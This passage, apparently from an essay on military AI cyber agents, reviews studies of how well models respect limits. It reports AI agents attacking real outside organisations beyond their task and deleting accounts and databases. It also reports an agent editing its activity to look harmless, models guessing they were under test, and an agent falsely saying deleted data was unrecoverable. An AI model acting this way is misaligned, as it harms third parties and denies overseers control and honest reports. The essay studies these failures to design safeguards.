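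AISI says the agents were trying to complete their task. This supports, with some reservations, the premise that agents pursue the test. Nobody had specifically told them not to use the internet in this way or deceive people, so they ignored an unstated limit that most people would have inferred. Errors in some prompts had also led agents to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

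An effect order could create the same pressure by accident, as the depot order does when the agent has no permitted way to reach 99 percent.

Giving the agent a way to quit seems to help. In one of Anthropic's replays, researchers told an unreleased model that it could end an impossible task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When they replayed a later part of the run, after the model had started debating whether its surroundings were real, it quit within ten turns only 40 percent of the time. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but the command for doing so was broken. It tried seven more times during the run and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. A military agent should therefore have a working way to report that it cannot carry out its order, preferably before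 it has spent hours trying.

### Do explicit prohibitions work?

The commander could forbid destruction. Anthropic's replays of another incident suggest that prohibitions can work well. During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name at a fictional company when it found a real company with almost the same name. The model recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and attacked it. Anthropic later returned the model to the point of the attack and varied the evidence it saw.

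| Evidence added | Only read pages or data | Went further, such as changing data or scanning | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The operator's note stopped the model completely, which is encouraging for anyone who writes orders. The notice on the system is less useful in war, because an adversary's depot presumably doesn't permit access either. A military agent has to ignore the depot's notice while respecting an identical one on the pharmacy's database, and it can learn which one to respect only from its order.

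Mythos 5 followed limits less reliably. Anthropic replayed moments when the model was about to do harm, adding a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. The surrounding program could repeat the reminder before every step, but even a fresh reminder failed in one replay in ten, and nobody seems to have tested whether constant repetition would keep working.

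AISI tested a more direct prohibition. On long tasks, an agent's record of its work becomes too long for the model, so the surrounding program periodically replaces it with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools so that it could not harm anyone.

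Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, although it could interpret them correctly. When the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The ban prevented most of the attacks, but stating the facts that justified it did not prevent any. This is a reason to write "do not erase data" in an order, rather than writing "the depot may have no backups" and relying on the agent to infer the ban.

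The 12 percent failure rate comes from only 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 percent. The test was also hard, because the model was already committed to an attack and the ban was in a summary that contradicted itself. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would often put such limits in the main instructions instead. But a military agent that worked alone for days would probably have to rely on summaries. If 20 such agents each had an independent 12 percent chance of failing, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one ignored the ban.

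A fixed list enforced outside the model avoids this problem for any action the program can recognise. Happe and colleagues similarly recommend that security-testing agents should not be able to carry out malicious operations without explicit human authorisation. Almost everything an intrusion agent does in an adversary's network is malicious in this sense, so a military version would have to single out the actions that destroy something or cannot be undone.

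### The cost of being noticed

Destruction is conspicuous, so an agent that has to stay hidden has a reason to avoid it. This is a good objection to the over-delivery argument while the agent is only exploring the network. The objection is much weaker once the agent has stopped the ordering service, because the staff will notice that anyway. They will also try to restore the service, which makes a lasting effect more useful to the agent. An agent that plans to delete itself has even less to lose from discovery.

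The risk of detection can also lead an AI agent to hide its actions instead of holding back. In the AISI incident, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

A more dependable drawback of destruction is that the agent may lose its own access. If it has to restart the service at 05:40 and place a test order, it needs a working server. This drawback applies only if the agent is ordered to restore the service, which is another reason to test for restoration.

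### Training to respect limits

AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it is given. If developers can train models to act this way, a model might refuse to destroy the depot's system even when destroying it would earn a higher score.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of such restraint in 100 simulated security challenges, each with a specified target. They measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone who was not part of the task. They also examined the models' written reasoning in the runs where the models held back.

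| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
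| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models that scored zero, Opus 5.5 is the more reassuring. Its reasoning mostly treated an attack as wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5's mostly treated it as difficult. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might carry out the attack.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, which is some evidence that training works. However, they also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better guessing that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra said in 89 percent of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32 percent may be a poor guide to what it would do on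 a real network.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The ranking is similar to AISI's, but 30 percent is far higher than AISI's 1 percent or 0.3 percent. A defence ministry should not enter any of these figures in a risk calculation as if it were a fixed property of the model.

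Military tasks would require more precise restraint than these studies measured, since they tested whether a model would attack outsiders at all. A military agent must be willing to break into a network without its owner's permission, stop one service without affecting the one beside it, and then restore the service it stopped. Training a model to refuse attacks on outsiders might make it useless for this work, while training it to carry them out might weaken the restraint it needs to stay within its orders.

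### Deleting data without a reason to

The over-delivery argument assumes that an agent destroys things to help it succeed, but some agents have destroyed things when it didn't help. Opus 4.7 deleted a user account at the real company it attacked, although its task was only to find a name. When researchers questioned it afterwards, it listed the deletion among the things it should not have done. A test for restoration might not prevent this kind of harm, because the deletion was not an attempt to pass a test.

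Agents also make such mistakes outside cyberattacks. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) notes that a planning error alone can lead an agent to a destructive, irreversible result, as incidents with ordinary commercial agents have repeatedly shown. In July 2025, for example, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

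Cases like this show that agents can break a plain instruction by accident, but they do not show how often, because people rarely report the cases where an agent follows the instruction. The agent's false statement about recovery is at least as relevant to a military order as the deletion. An agent may not try to restore the depot's records at 05:40 if it wrongly believes they are gone, or may erase them at midnight if it wrongly believes they are safe. Lemkin owned the database and could check the agent's statement by attempting a recovery. In an adversary's network, the depot's administrator is best placed to attempt one and has no reason to tell the attacker whether it worked.
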